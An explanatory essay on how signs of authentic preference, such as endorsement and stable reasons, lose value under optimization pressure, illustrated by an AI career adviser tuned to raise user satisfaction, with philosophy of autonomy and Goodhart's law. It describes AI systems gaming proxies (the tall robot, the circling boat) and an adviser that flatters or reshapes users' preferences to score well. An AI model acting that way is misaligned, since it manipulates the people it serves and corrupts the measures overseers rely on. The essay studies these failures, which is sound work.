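# Tests of Autonomous Preference Under Optimization Pressure

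## What does a test of autonomy observe, and what is it meant to show?

Personal autonomy means acting on motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or compulsion. Nobody can observe it directly, so doctors, courts and AI developers rely on signs, such as whether a person approves of what she wants, can give reasons for it, and still wants it a few months later. A test of autonomy is any such sign that someone uses to decide whether a preference is the person's own. These tests become harder to interpret when an influencer (any person, firm or AI system able to change what someone wants, believes or says) stands to gain if the person passes.

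Suppose an accountant spends a year talking over her working life with an AI adviser. She starts out wanting to become a partner in her firm and ends up wanting to retrain as a teacher. She says she is glad of the change, and she has good reasons: she likes explaining things, she has enough savings to cover the lower pay, and the partners she knows seem miserable. Her friends ask her about it again in spring and in summer, and she doesn't waver. Is the new preference hers?

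If the adviser had been an old friend, hardly anyone would think to ask. But if the company behind the adviser had adjusted it over successive versions to raise the share of users who say they are glad of their decisions, the accountant's words and conduct would seem to prove less, even though they were exactly the same. How much less depends partly on what makes a preference a person's own and on what happens to a measure when someone optimizes for it.

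### What makes a preference someone's own

An authentic preference is one that counts as the person's own under a given account of autonomy. The definition depends on the account because philosophers have not settled on one. They agree that brainwashing and addiction are standard threats to autonomy but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains, disagree about why these threats stop a person from governing herself.

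The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes that a person can be autonomous in general and still lack autonomy over one desire, as some smokers do. We can therefore doubt this preference of the accountant's without doubting her competence. The entry also notes that any plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous. A standard that rejected every preference with an outside cause would reject most people's ambitions, including the accountant's old wish to make partner, which may have come from her parents.

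Some accounts hold that a motive is a person's own if it coheres with an attitude that represents her point of view. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt located that point of view in desires about desires. A person has a "second-order volition", in his terms, when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. He illustrated this with drug addicts who share the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, but it always loses, and he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would revive the craving if it faded, so he has made the desire his own, even though it would have moved him anyway. Gary Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is just another desire, and a person might care as little about it as about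 any other. He looked instead to her values, roughly the ends she would defend in a cool moment free of self-deception. Michael Bratman added long-term plans. The accountant's wish to teach is her own on all of these versions if she wants it to move her, thinks teaching is worth doing and has built her plans around it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a strict coherence view makes no distinction based on where those attitudes came from.

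John Martin Fischer, Mark Ravizza and Susan Wolf think self-government depends partly on how a person responds to the world outside her mind. On their accounts, she governs herself only if her motives, or the processes that produce them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against acting as she does. If the local schools began laying off teachers and no such news could change the accountant's preference, her gladness would not make it autonomous. Wolf also requires the capacity to identify right and wrong, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls normative competency. The standard objection to these accounts is that a person who governs herself badly still governs herself. Othello may be too jealous to take in the evidence that his wife is faithful, but killing her is still his own act.

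John Christman and Alfred Mele emphasize the person's own reasoning and how she acquired the preference. A self-governing person can evaluate her motives against her other beliefs and desires and change them accordingly, even if many of those beliefs are false. If someone's education removed that ability, her educators would in effect govern her. In *History and Personal Autonomy* (online 2020), Mele quotes Christman's 1991 condition that the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. The accountant meets this condition if she can go back through the year's conversations, including the adviser's choices about which careers to bring up, and find nothing she would have resisted. *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (Hyun 1999) similarly defines authentic values as those with a causal history free of coercion and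 manipulation.

Some cases are awkward for the historical view. A person may be happy to have a desire and still resent how she got it. A deeper difficulty is saying which influences spoil her reasoning. Answering "the ones that undermine autonomy" is circular, because autonomy is what needs explaining, and it is very hard to identify these influences without relying on that answer somewhere.

Paul Benson, Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar look at how the person regards herself and how she stands with other people. Benson requires that she regard herself as worthy to act, which takes some trust in her own judgment. A year of good advice might leave the accountant unwilling to decide anything alone, and under Benson's condition that would count against the autonomy of her new preference, however much she liked it. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann 2008) distinguishes accounts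 on which relationships help to cause autonomy from accounts on which they are part of what autonomy is. Stronger, "substantive" accounts also exclude some preferences because of their content, so that nobody can autonomously choose slavery, for example. These accounts give up neutrality about how people should live. If a freely chosen life of obedience cannot count as autonomous, "autonomous" starts to mean living in a way that the theorist finds acceptable.

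Finally, incompatibilists hold that a motive is not a person's own if causes outside her control fully determined it. Their view doesn't distinguish the adviser's influence from that of her upbringing, so it is little help in designing a test.

### Five observable signs

These accounts point to different evidence. In the accountant's case it might look like this.

| Sign | What an observer could record | Account that makes it relevant |
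|---|---|---|
| Endorsement report | She says she is glad to want this, or glad of the adviser's part in it | Coherence with a higher-order attitude |
| Deliberation trace | The reasons she considered or gave, in her messages or in an interview | Responsiveness to reasons and to her own reasoning |
| Consistency check | Whether the wish to teach fits her other aims, and whether she repeats it months later | Coherence, especially with lasting values and plans |
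| Record of how the preference arose | The year's transcripts, and what the adviser raised or left out | Personal history |
| Ability to revise | Whether new facts could change her mind, and whether she can disagree with the adviser or stop using it | Responsiveness to reasons and reasoning; self-trust |

Each of these signs is only evidence of the condition. An endorsement report, for example, is a person's statement about a second-order volition, which is a state of her will. Frankfurt accepted that people can be wrong about what they want, and that they deceive themselves about their second-order desires as readily as about their other desires. Watson added that some desires colour a person's judgment while they last, so that she calls something worthwhile only while she wants it. Even a sincere report can therefore mislead, which is a good reason to ask the accountant more than once.

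The reasons she gives may also not be the ones that moved her. Critics of Frankfurt's approach have long complained that when we reflect on our motives, we are often just rationalizing. Transcripts record only what happened, but reasons-responsiveness and Christman's condition both depend partly on what would have happened if the facts, or her attention, had been different, and an observer has to infer that.

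Tests of autonomy can also fail people who are autonomous. People have many traits that are authentically theirs but that they don't approve of. They also act out of character, or drop a plan they made years ago, without losing control of themselves. If autonomy required wanting the same thing as last year, the accountant would fail simply for having changed her mind, and so would everyone who has changed careers.

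### Why institutions and developers need signs at all

Despite these gaps, institutions can't leave the question to the accountant and her friends, because they attach consequences to the answer. In much of political theory and medical ethics, a decision must be autonomous before others are obliged to leave it alone. The Belmont Report of 1979, which set out American guidelines for research on human subjects, asked researchers to treat participants as autonomous and to protect those with diminished autonomy. In practice, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, this took the form of informed consent. Unlike a second-order volition, consent can be recorded on a signed form that a hospital keeps on file.

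Scale increases the need for comparable measures. A teacher may know a pupil's work in detail, but a school system relies on grades because it can compare them across schools and combine them. The blog post *Goodhart as epistemologist* attributes to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen the claim that this need changes what people care about, even when nobody is gaming the system. An AI developer with millions of users has an even greater need for such measures. It cannot interview each user about how their ambitions developed, and common training methods require a score for each response. A thumbs-up, a survey answer or a user's return the next day can supply that score. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something hard to measure.

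The hospital uses the form to decide whether to go ahead, but the developer may use the rating to decide how the adviser will talk to people from now on. If it does, the system that influences the accountant is being optimized to produce the same rating that is taken as a sign of her autonomy.

### Goodhart's law, when the thing measured is a person

The economist Charles Goodhart met the problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began setting money supply targets to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each bank tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down. An oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he was struck by how the worst breakdowns seemed to come in the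 measures the banks had chosen as targets.

Goodhart made the point that year at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, in a paper on Britain's experience that he reprinted in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*. Goodhart's law, in his wording, is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

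Goodhart calls the remark a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Somewhat firmer support soon came from Andersen's 1985 comparison of developed economies, reported in *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper. Andersen found that in each country the targeted measure of money related to the wider economy differently from the untargeted ones. The word "tend" matters because optimizing a proxy sometimes serves the real goal and sometimes harms it. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi discuss formal attempts to tell these cases apart.

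Part of Goodhart's explanation is that people change their behaviour once a target gives them a reason to. He adds that authorities who set a target like to show they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation that helps them do so. A company that advertises how satisfied its users are would have much the same temptation.

Later writers speak of "optimization pressure" on a proxy, as in the forum post *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*. The phrase refers to how hard a process searches for whatever scores well, and over how wide a range of options. An adviser is under very little of this pressure if it only chooses between two closing sentences, and under a great deal if its training compares millions of conversations and it can vary its topics, tone and timing.

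This pressure can change more in a person than it does in the usual examples. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who know the formula that will score them, as loan applicants might, and who manipulate their data at some cost to look better on it. The statistician sees x + a, where x is the person's true characteristic and a is the manipulation. Because x is fixed, a statistician who knows the costs can predict the manipulation and adjust the formula to cancel it. The accountant's adviser might likewise get her to say she is glad when she isn't. But it might also change what she wants, and then how she feels about wanting it, in which case her report is true and there is no fixed x to recover. On a strict coherence view there may be nothing to correct either, which is why philosophers still argue over whether an engineered preference can be a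 person's own.

This can happen even if the influencer doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. Machine-learning researchers have seen the same pattern in systems with no such intent. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026) describes a robot trained to move quickly that made itself very tall and fell over, and a simulated racing boat that drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. In both cases, training reinforced whatever scored well.

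The adviser's developers could reach the same result just as innocently. Suppose they test twenty versions and keep the one whose users most often report being glad of their decisions. That version may have won because it helps people think, because it praises a choice just before the survey appears, or because it steers people towards careers they will find easy to defend to their friends. The comparison ranks versions by the reports alone, so the developers can keep any of these three kinds of adviser without knowing which one they have.

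## If an engineered preference passes the test, is it still the person's own?

Suppose the version the developers kept changes what people want. The accountant now really wants to teach, and she is glad that she does. Whether her gladness is good evidence that the preference is her own depends on how endorsement relates to autonomy.

Goodhart's law applies when a measure is supposed to track something separate from it. A patient who holds a thermometer against a lamp can get a fever reading without having a fever. In an election, getting the most votes is winning, so votes remain a good measure of winning however skilled candidates become at getting them. If endorsement is evidence of autonomy in the way a thermometer reading is evidence of fever, an adviser that has become good at producing endorsement may produce it in people whose preferences aren't their own. But perhaps endorsing a desire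 is what makes it one's own. In that case, an adviser that produces endorsement also produces autonomy, and endorsement remains a good measure of it.

On this second reading, endorsement defines autonomy, but an insincere survey answer still doesn't show that a preference is autonomous. The two readings lead to different conclusions only when the adviser has changed the accountant's actual attitude and the accountant reports it accurately.

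### Why the origin might not matter

Frankfurt took the definitional side. Cyr, in *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists*, quotes a 2002 reply in which Frankfurt wrote that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt also required the desire to fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's mind. He thought that if these conditions were met, a manipulator could give someone a whole new character, and that person would be morally responsible for what he then did with it. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and Frankfurt saw no reason to care whether those circumstances were natural forces or another person's designs.

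Watson made the idea more exact. Compatibilists believe that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Any conditions a compatibilist sets for free agency can all hold in a deterministic world, so a powerful enough being could create such a world on purpose, choosing a starting point that leads to people who meet every condition. A compatibilist who still wants to call these people unfree has to explain why a designer would make them unfree when blind causes with the same effects would not.

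Cyr's own argument starts from childhood. Anyone who is responsible for anything must have been responsible for some first act, perhaps at the age of four or five. She can't have been responsible for the character she acted from, because she hadn't yet done anything that could make her responsible for it. Cyr argues that if a child can be responsible when she acts from a character she was given, so can an adult who was given her character last night.

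These arguments are about moral responsibility, but much of their reasoning also applies to whether a preference is a person's own. The accountant must have formed her first preference of her own from values she hadn't chosen. That is a serious problem for any account on which a preference is hers only if she helped to shape the values behind it. It is less of a problem for an account that requires only that certain influences be absent, because its defender can say that nobody tampered with the child. Cyr would answer that the tampering makes no relevant difference, since neither the child nor the altered adult had any say in the values she acts from.

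Someone who accepts the definitional reading can still object to what the adviser's company did. In *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, Christman distinguishes the psychological condition of governing oneself from the right not to be treated in certain ways. Parents violate that right if they keep secretly buying their adolescent daughter's clothes before she can choose any, even though her ability to choose is intact. The company might likewise have wronged the accountant while leaving her with a preference that is entirely her own.

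### Two identical minds

Mele's best-known counterexample concerns a woman named Beth, who was petty and somewhat cruel as a teenager but worked hard on her character and became one of the kindest people on Earth. One night while she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants those of Chuck, a contented murderer who spent years training himself out of guilt and squeamishness. Beth wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, because the team has left her memory alone. But when she thinks it over, she finds it fits all her values, concludes that morality is a system for weaklings, and kills him that afternoon. The team restores her old values the following night.

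Beth wholeheartedly endorses the killing, and the desire is well integrated with the rest of her mind that day. The desire therefore meets Frankfurt's conditions for being her own, but most people would say that it is Chuck's desire in Beth's head.

An observer might at least notice Beth's surprise. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) discusses a cleaner case, that of "psychological twins", in which two people have exactly similar minds but only one acquired hers in the ordinary way. Suppose Nora's values grew out of her upbringing and experience, while a neurologist implanted the same values in Iris against her will.

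1. A test that reads only the present mind is a rule, T, that gives one verdict for each possible state of mind.
2. Nora and Iris are in the same state, m.
3. T therefore gives both of them the same verdict, T(m).
4. If Nora's preference is her own and Iris's is not, T(m) is wrong about one of them.

It makes no difference whether T is a single survey question, a week of interviews or a complete brain scan. Giving the twins new facts doesn't help, because two people in the same state will, chance aside, respond to the same facts in the same way. Asking them where their values came from doesn't help either, because if their minds match exactly, so do their memories, and Iris will sincerely describe Nora's childhood as her own.

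No such pair exists, and a real neurologist would leave traces somewhere. But real tests measure very little of anyone's mind, so an influencer can get people to pass a survey just by making their answers match Nora's, without making them into her twin.

None of this refutes Frankfurt, who would reject the supposition in step 4. He would say that if the twins' minds are the same, Iris's preference is as much her own as Nora's is, and T has made no mistake. Whether that conclusion is acceptable depends on how firmly one believes that something is wrong with Iris's case beyond what the neurologist did to her.

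Cyr thinks that Beth is responsible for killing George, but only slightly, roughly as a young child would be, and that Chuck is far more responsible because he had some control over what he became. On this view, a person's present mind determines whether she is responsible, and her history helps determine how much. If ownership of a preference works the same way, the four steps also apply to the degree of ownership. A test of the present mind could show that the accountant's wish to teach is hers to some extent, but not whether it is barely or fully hers, which is what her friends would want to know.

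Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends blaming Beth on other grounds. He argues that blame responds to the ill will people show us, and that Beth shows ill will when she treats her own wishes as a good enough reason to kill. Her victim can see this without knowing whether she had any part in making herself that way. This is a plausible account of blame, but it doesn't settle much about autonomy. The accountant's friends want to know whose will they are seeing, not whether to resent her, and Talbert acknowledges that critics may raise the same doubt about Beth's ill will.

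Another way out is David Shoemaker's proposal that mind-controlled people can't critically reflect on their implanted motives. If that were always true, no manipulated person would have an exact psychological twin who wasn't manipulated, and a careful enough examination could detect the manipulation. Weimer replies that a manipulator can plant new values at the centre of a person's identity, so that she reflects as well as ever but judges everything else about herself by those values. Beth does this when she decides that she has finally seen through morality.

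In the accountant's case, the implanted value might be the conviction that a job is worth having only if it helps people directly. When she judges her old wish to make partner by that standard, it looks like vanity, and the drop in salary seems acceptable. Further reflection makes teaching look even better. Yet fixed standards are normal, and someone who grew up among generous people also judges her own conduct by generosity and seldom questions generosity itself. Weimer's point explains why reflection can fail to expose an implanted value, but it doesn't give an observer a way to recognise one.

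### Repairs that look at the process

If a person's present state of mind isn't enough to make her attitudes her own, the natural fix is to add a condition on how she came to have them. Gerald Dworkin, whose account resembles Frankfurt's, called his condition procedural independence. In the 1981 version that Christman quotes, a person must identify with his desires, and nothing may have influenced him in ways that make the identification "in some way alien to the individual". Dworkin said that spelling out this condition requires distinguishing influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them.

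Procedural independence would be of little help to an observer with the year's transcripts. She could see that the adviser praised the accountant's patience eleven times and never mentioned that many new teachers leave the job, but she would still have to decide whether this subverted the accountant's judgment or offered overdue encouragement. The concept is useful for directing her attention to the process, but it mostly names the condition she is looking for without giving her a way to identify it.

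It also led to the best-known objection to accounts of this kind. Irving Thalberg pointed out that if the act of identifying with a desire must itself be autonomous, the person seems to need a second act of identifying with the first, and then a third of identifying with the second. The accountant wants to teach, and she approves of wanting to. If that approval is hers because she approves of it in turn, the same question comes up about the new approval, and so on without end. Stopping at some level isn't satisfactory either, since the desires at the bottom would then be autonomous only because of attitudes at the top that are not. Christman calls this the "ab initio problem."

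Anderson (2008), in *Disputing Autonomy*, sorts hierarchical theories by how they respond. Frankfurt and Bratman look for something in the structure of the will that ends the series, while Dworkin, Christman and Mele rely on the procedure by which the person arrived at her attitudes. In 1987, Frankfurt proposed that an endorsement needs no further backing if it is decisive, meaning that the person has no reservations and believes that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. Christman responded by imagining a hypnotist who implants a desire along with an instruction to keep identifying with it even after learning about the hypnosis. The subject's endorsement would be fully decisive. Decisiveness depends only on a person's present state of mind, so if Nora's endorsement is decisive, Iris's is too.

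The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that the series can't end with the desire to govern oneself, the only plausible candidate for an attitude that nobody can disown. If that desire lies behind everything a person does, it also lies behind what she does when she fails to govern herself, so it can't distinguish self-governed actions from the others. A "passive" account, such as Sarah Buss's, avoids the regress by dropping the requirement that a person sanction her motives. But Taylor, in *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive*, argues that Buss's account is incomplete without a satisfactory account of development, which makes the person's past relevant again.

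### Christman's conditions and Alice's heroin

Christman's 1991 proposal directly addressed how the desire developed. It required that the person did not resist that development, or would not have, and that her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibited self-reflection. Her reflection also had to be minimally rational and free of self-deception. These conditions distinguish the twins, since Iris fought the neurologist and Nora had nothing to fight. They also give an observer evidence to look for, such as transcripts in which the accountant objected every time the adviser brought up teaching.

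The test is difficult to apply to people who did not object, because the verdict depends on what they would have done. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) concedes that hypothetical conditions are "notoriously problematic", because all sorts of accidents could change the outcome.

Slow influence makes the problem worse. By June the accountant is judging the adviser's suggestions by values it helped form in March. She may never find anything to resist, even if the whole sequence would have appalled her in January.

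The rationality requirement can't fill this gap, because Christman deliberately kept it minimal. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he requires little more than that a person's beliefs and desires not be manifestly inconsistent. He had good reason for this, since if autonomy required reasons that are good by some outside standard, it would no longer depend on the person's own decisions and so would not be self-government. But a competent manipulator can produce consistent desires. Christman himself made this point against theories that equate autonomy with an integrated character, because conditioning can make an entire life coherent. Ruling out manipulation therefore depends on the clause about factors that inhibit self-reflection, and an observer needs to know what those factors are.

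In 1993 Mele found a different gap in Christman's conditions. In his example, Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict to study the experience from the inside. She succeeds, but later learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she realised. She judges it best to get rid of the desire at once, and can't. Nobody deceived or pressured her, and the desire developed just as she planned, so under Christman's conditions it is autonomous and will always remain so, even though she is plainly stuck with it. Mele concluded that a person who has a desire over some period has it autonomously only if she can shed it during that period or does not rationally judge it best to do so. Christman told Mele that he wanted the rationality requirement to cover the present as well as the past.

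Weimer argues that even Mele's condition is too permissive. He imagines a second addict who has enormous willpower and good access to treatment, and who could stop if she judged it best. But the addiction keeps her from ever asking whether she should, and would keep her from thinking clearly about the question if she did. She satisfies the condition only because she never forms the judgment that would reveal the problem. Similarly, an engineered preference could persist even in someone able to drop it, if it kept them from wondering whether they should.

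### Bypassing and being stuck

In his later theory, Mele combined a condition on the past with one on the present. A person is compelled to have an attitude, in his technical sense, if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and, as a result, she is practically unable to shed it. These capacities include assessing and revising her values and identifying with them after informed, critical reflection. An attitude is practically unsheddable if her psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions that would let her drop it, and those conditions won't arise on their own. Mele made exceptions for people who arranged the bypassing themselves and for people who already had attitudes of their own that would support the new one.

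He had good reason not to rely on unsheddability alone. Luther reportedly said that he could do no other, and a devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children. Few people would deny that these commitments are the men's own. The history of the commitments is supposed to explain why Luther differs from Iris.

Of all these repairs, bypassing comes closest to something an investigator could establish. Surgery on a sleeping woman leaves records, and nobody needs a theory of autonomy to see that it went around her judgment. The trouble is that Mele's conditions fit surgery much better than they fit advice. Everything the adviser did, it did by talking. The accountant weighed what it said, asked questions and made up her mind. If she can still drop the plan, she isn't compelled in Mele's sense, however carefully the company tuned the adviser. (Mele offered this as one way for an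 attitude to fail to be a person's own, and there may be others.)

If we stretch the idea, flattery or a skilful choice of topics might be said to bypass a person's capacities even when she is thinking the whole time. But the investigator then has to decide which ways of engaging someone's judgment count as going around it, and this returns her to Dworkin's distinction between influences that subvert the critical faculties and those that improve them.

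### Telling the person how it happened

Christman later changed the question from how the person felt while the trait was developing to how she would feel if she knew its history. *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* gives the example of a devoted revolutionary who has suppressed the memory that her devotion began with kidnapping and torture. If she would disavow the cause on realising this, her autonomy is in question. In general, a person is autonomous with respect to a trait if she would not feel deeply alienated from it when she reflected on it in light of how it developed. Alienation means feeling the trait as a constraint, almost an external force, and wanting to reject it and resist its effects. A person can have mixed feelings about a trait and still be autonomous with respect to it.

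This is more useful to an observer than any of the earlier repairs, because it suggests an experiment. Somebody could show the accountant how the company chose among its twenty versions, which topics her adviser avoided, and what the winning version did differently. If she is horrified and wants nothing more to do with teaching, that counts heavily against the preference.

The test can separate Nora from Iris, since each would hear a different story about her past, but only if the mind they share would object to Iris's story. Weimer suspects that this is a general weakness, because the person's response to the disclosure depends on her present mind, which the manipulator made. A manipulator who expects disclosure can make her indifferent to it. Christman had raised the same worry in 1991 about a similar proposal by Robert Young, namely that strong enough conditioning might survive the person's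 learning where it came from. Indifference could mean that the accountant has found a vocation and doesn't much mind how, or that the adviser also taught her not to mind.

The result also depends on how much alienation disqualifies a preference. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, complains that Christman shifts between alienation and deep alienation. If any alienation disqualifies a preference, the test is as demanding as the wholehearted identification that Christman wanted to replace. If only deep alienation does, the test excludes little beyond severe inner division, and a person who feels only uneasy after the disclosure will pass. Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous and look further when something challenges that presumption. A company's interest in the accountant's answer seems a fair ground for a challenge, but someone then has to settle that challenge.

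As a safeguard, Christman requires that the reflection not be the product of distorting factors that guarantee its result, such as torture, intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, or an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions. In theory this stops Thalberg's regress, because the absence of a drug is a fact that no higher self has to approve. But for anyone applying the test, the regress returns as a problem of evidence. Someone has to certify that the accountant's reflection was undistorted, and she can't do it herself, because her assurance would come from the reflection in doubt.

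The certificate is easy to get when the concern is drugs, because a laboratory can test her blood without asking what she thinks of teaching. If the concern is instead a year of conversation, the investigator would have to find out which questions the adviser discouraged and then decide how much discouragement is too much, using a standard that the adviser hadn't helped to set.

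## Why does a measure fail when a system optimizes for it?

The investigator has to judge the accountant by something observable, and the adviser has had a year to affect what the investigator observes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can happen at once, but some damage a test of autonomy much more than others.

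### Four kinds of failure

Regressional failure comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a person's score on a survey is the autonomy of her preference plus a random error, such as the effect of her mood that day. Selecting only the highest scores then favors good moods as well as autonomous preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate the size of this effect when autonomy and error are independent and normally distributed. The share of a high score that reflects autonomy is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)), where G is the goal, here autonomy, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If mood varies as much as autonomy does, a preference that scores four points above average is typically only two points more autonomous than average. This happens with every inexact measure, but it is fairly harmless because a higher score still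 indicates more autonomy, though less than the score suggests.

Extremal failure happens when optimization pushes the proxy into a range where nobody has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for. The same can happen when the persistence of a preference is used to measure how much thought is behind it. Someone who still wants the same thing after three months has probably thought about it more than someone who has already dropped it, but a person who gives the same answer every week for two years, in nearly the same words, may have stopped thinking about it.

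Causal failure happens when the optimizer acts on the measure itself, or on something that leads to it. People who have thought a decision through can usually explain it, so a good explanation is a sign of thought. But if the adviser gives the accountant a good explanation, she can repeat it to her friends without having done the thinking. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and compare it to a teacher who changes the grades.

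The adviser might instead act on an intermediate step. If thinking a decision through makes people confident, and confident people say they are glad, then praise that makes her confident will get the same answer. Or the adviser might act on a shared cause, for instance by persuading her to take an unhurried week over the decision, which would probably make the preference both more her own and easier to explain. As Manheim and Garrabrant note, acting on a shared cause need not make the outcome worse, though the measure may then be less useful for further optimization.

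Adversarial failure involves a second party with its own goals. If a regulator certifies only advisers whose users can give three reasons for their decisions, a company that knows the rule can have its adviser rehearse three reasons with each user the day before the interview. The standard example comes from colonial India, where British officials supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant class the ordinary cobra case as metric manipulation by someone responding to an incentive, so it is a causal failure in which a second party does the manipulating.

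### What a pass is worth

Regressional and extremal failure can occur even when someone only selects among existing options. An employer who hires the applicants with the best test scores may get a few who were just lucky, but she hasn't changed any of them. The adviser does change its users, and each of its twenty versions affects them differently. Its developers are therefore choosing an intervention when they pick a version, though they may think of it as mere selection.

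This makes causal failure the most serious of the four for a test of autonomy. The influencer can produce the sign of autonomy without the autonomy, even if everyone was right about how the sign used to work. Researchers could validate a survey flawlessly on a million people who had never used the adviser and still know very little about what a pass means among its users.

Suppose nobody is trying to influence a group of 1,000 people, and 700 of them have authentic preferences. The test passes 90% of those 700 people (630) and 20% of the other 300 (60). Of the 690 who pass, 630 have authentic preferences, or about 91%. This is an example of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The test is useful here because a pass raises the probability that someone's preferences are authentic from 70% to about 91%.

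| Situation | Preferences that are authentic | Authentic ones that pass | Inauthentic ones that pass | Everyone who passes | Authentic share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 70% | 90% | 20% | 69% | 91% |
| The influencer gets inauthentic preferences to pass | 70% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| The influencer also induces new preferences | 40% | 90% | 99% | 95% | 38% |

In the second row, the influencer has raised the pass rate of inauthentic preferences to 90%. Both kinds now pass equally often, so we learn nothing from a pass and the figure goes back to 70%.

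The third row is worse in two ways. The influencer has replaced some people's own preferences with induced ones, so only 40% of people have authentic preferences, and the induced preferences pass 99% of the time because the influencer shaped them to. A preference that passes now has a 38% chance of being authentic, slightly below the 40% rate among everyone tested. A preference that fails has an 87% chance of being authentic, because out of every 1,000 people, 40 with authentic preferences fail and only 6 with induced ones do.

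A company that tracked only its pass rate would see it rise from 69% to 90% to 95% and conclude that its users were becoming more autonomous. An outside observer who trusted the original validation study would still assume that each pass had a 91% chance of being correct.

Frankfurt would accept the arithmetic, but he would count an induced preference as authentic if its holder sincerely endorsed it. On his view, the rate at which inauthentic preferences pass the test could therefore rise only through insincere or mistaken answers.

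### What happens to the things nobody measures

An endorsement survey leaves out a lot, including whether the person could still change her mind. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens to the things a proxy leaves out. In their model, the state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible level. More of any feature is better, but every feature uses limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another. A person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the features, and the robot raises the proxy as far as the resources allow.

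Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmeasured feature ends up at its lowest possible level. To prove this, suppose the process settled with some unmeasured feature still above its lowest level. The robot could lower that feature a little, which would free some resources without changing the proxy, and then use those resources to increase a measured feature, which would raise the proxy. So the proxy wasn't yet at its maximum, and the process hadn't settled.

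Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a content recommendation site whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. They optimized every possible pair of these as a proxy for all four. In every case, total value eventually fell below its starting level.

Their second theorem is supposed to explain why. It assumes, roughly, that value can't stay above any given level while some feature goes to positive or negative infinity. Under that assumption, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes value below any given level, provided the lower bound on some unmeasured feature is low enough.

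In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth accepts the first theorem but objects to what the second is supposed to establish. One problem is the condition about floors, which doesn't guarantee harm because an unmeasured feature may be unable to fall very far. The condition also excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level, even though a proxy can fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

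Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every one of the best achievable states has at least one unmeasured feature above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to a best state, because it ends with every unmeasured feature at its floor. Actual Balance is stronger. It holds if some unmeasured feature is above its floor now, and every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than if we had done nothing.

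Neth's numerical example about happiness and beauty also applies to the accountant. Let x be her measured endorsement of her new plan and y her capacity to reconsider it, which nobody measures. Neither can go below zero, and the total value is x + y. Her conversations with the adviser are limited, so 2^x + 2^y may not exceed 20. Each further unit of either quality uses up twice as much of that limit as the one before.

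She does best by balancing the two at about 3.32 each, for a total value of 6.64. An adviser that maximizes x alone will push y down to 0. That leaves 19 for 2^x, so x and the total value both end at about 4.25. She has lost 1.75 if she started at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but gained 0.25 if she started at (2, 2), with a value of 4.

Minimal Balance holds from either starting point because the best state has plenty of y. Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). A person who starts with little endorsement and little capacity to reconsider can end up better off even if the adviser removes all of that capacity, though she ends up 2.4 below the best possible outcome.

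Starting from (3, 3), the adviser can first use the spare resources to raise x to 3.58 without changing y, which raises the total value to 6.58. Lowering y to 2 then raises x to 4 but reduces the total to 6, and lowering y to 1 raises x to 4.17 but reduces the total to 5.17. Giving up the last unit of y raises x by only 0.08. The measured score rises throughout, and an observer who checked early would have seen real improvement.

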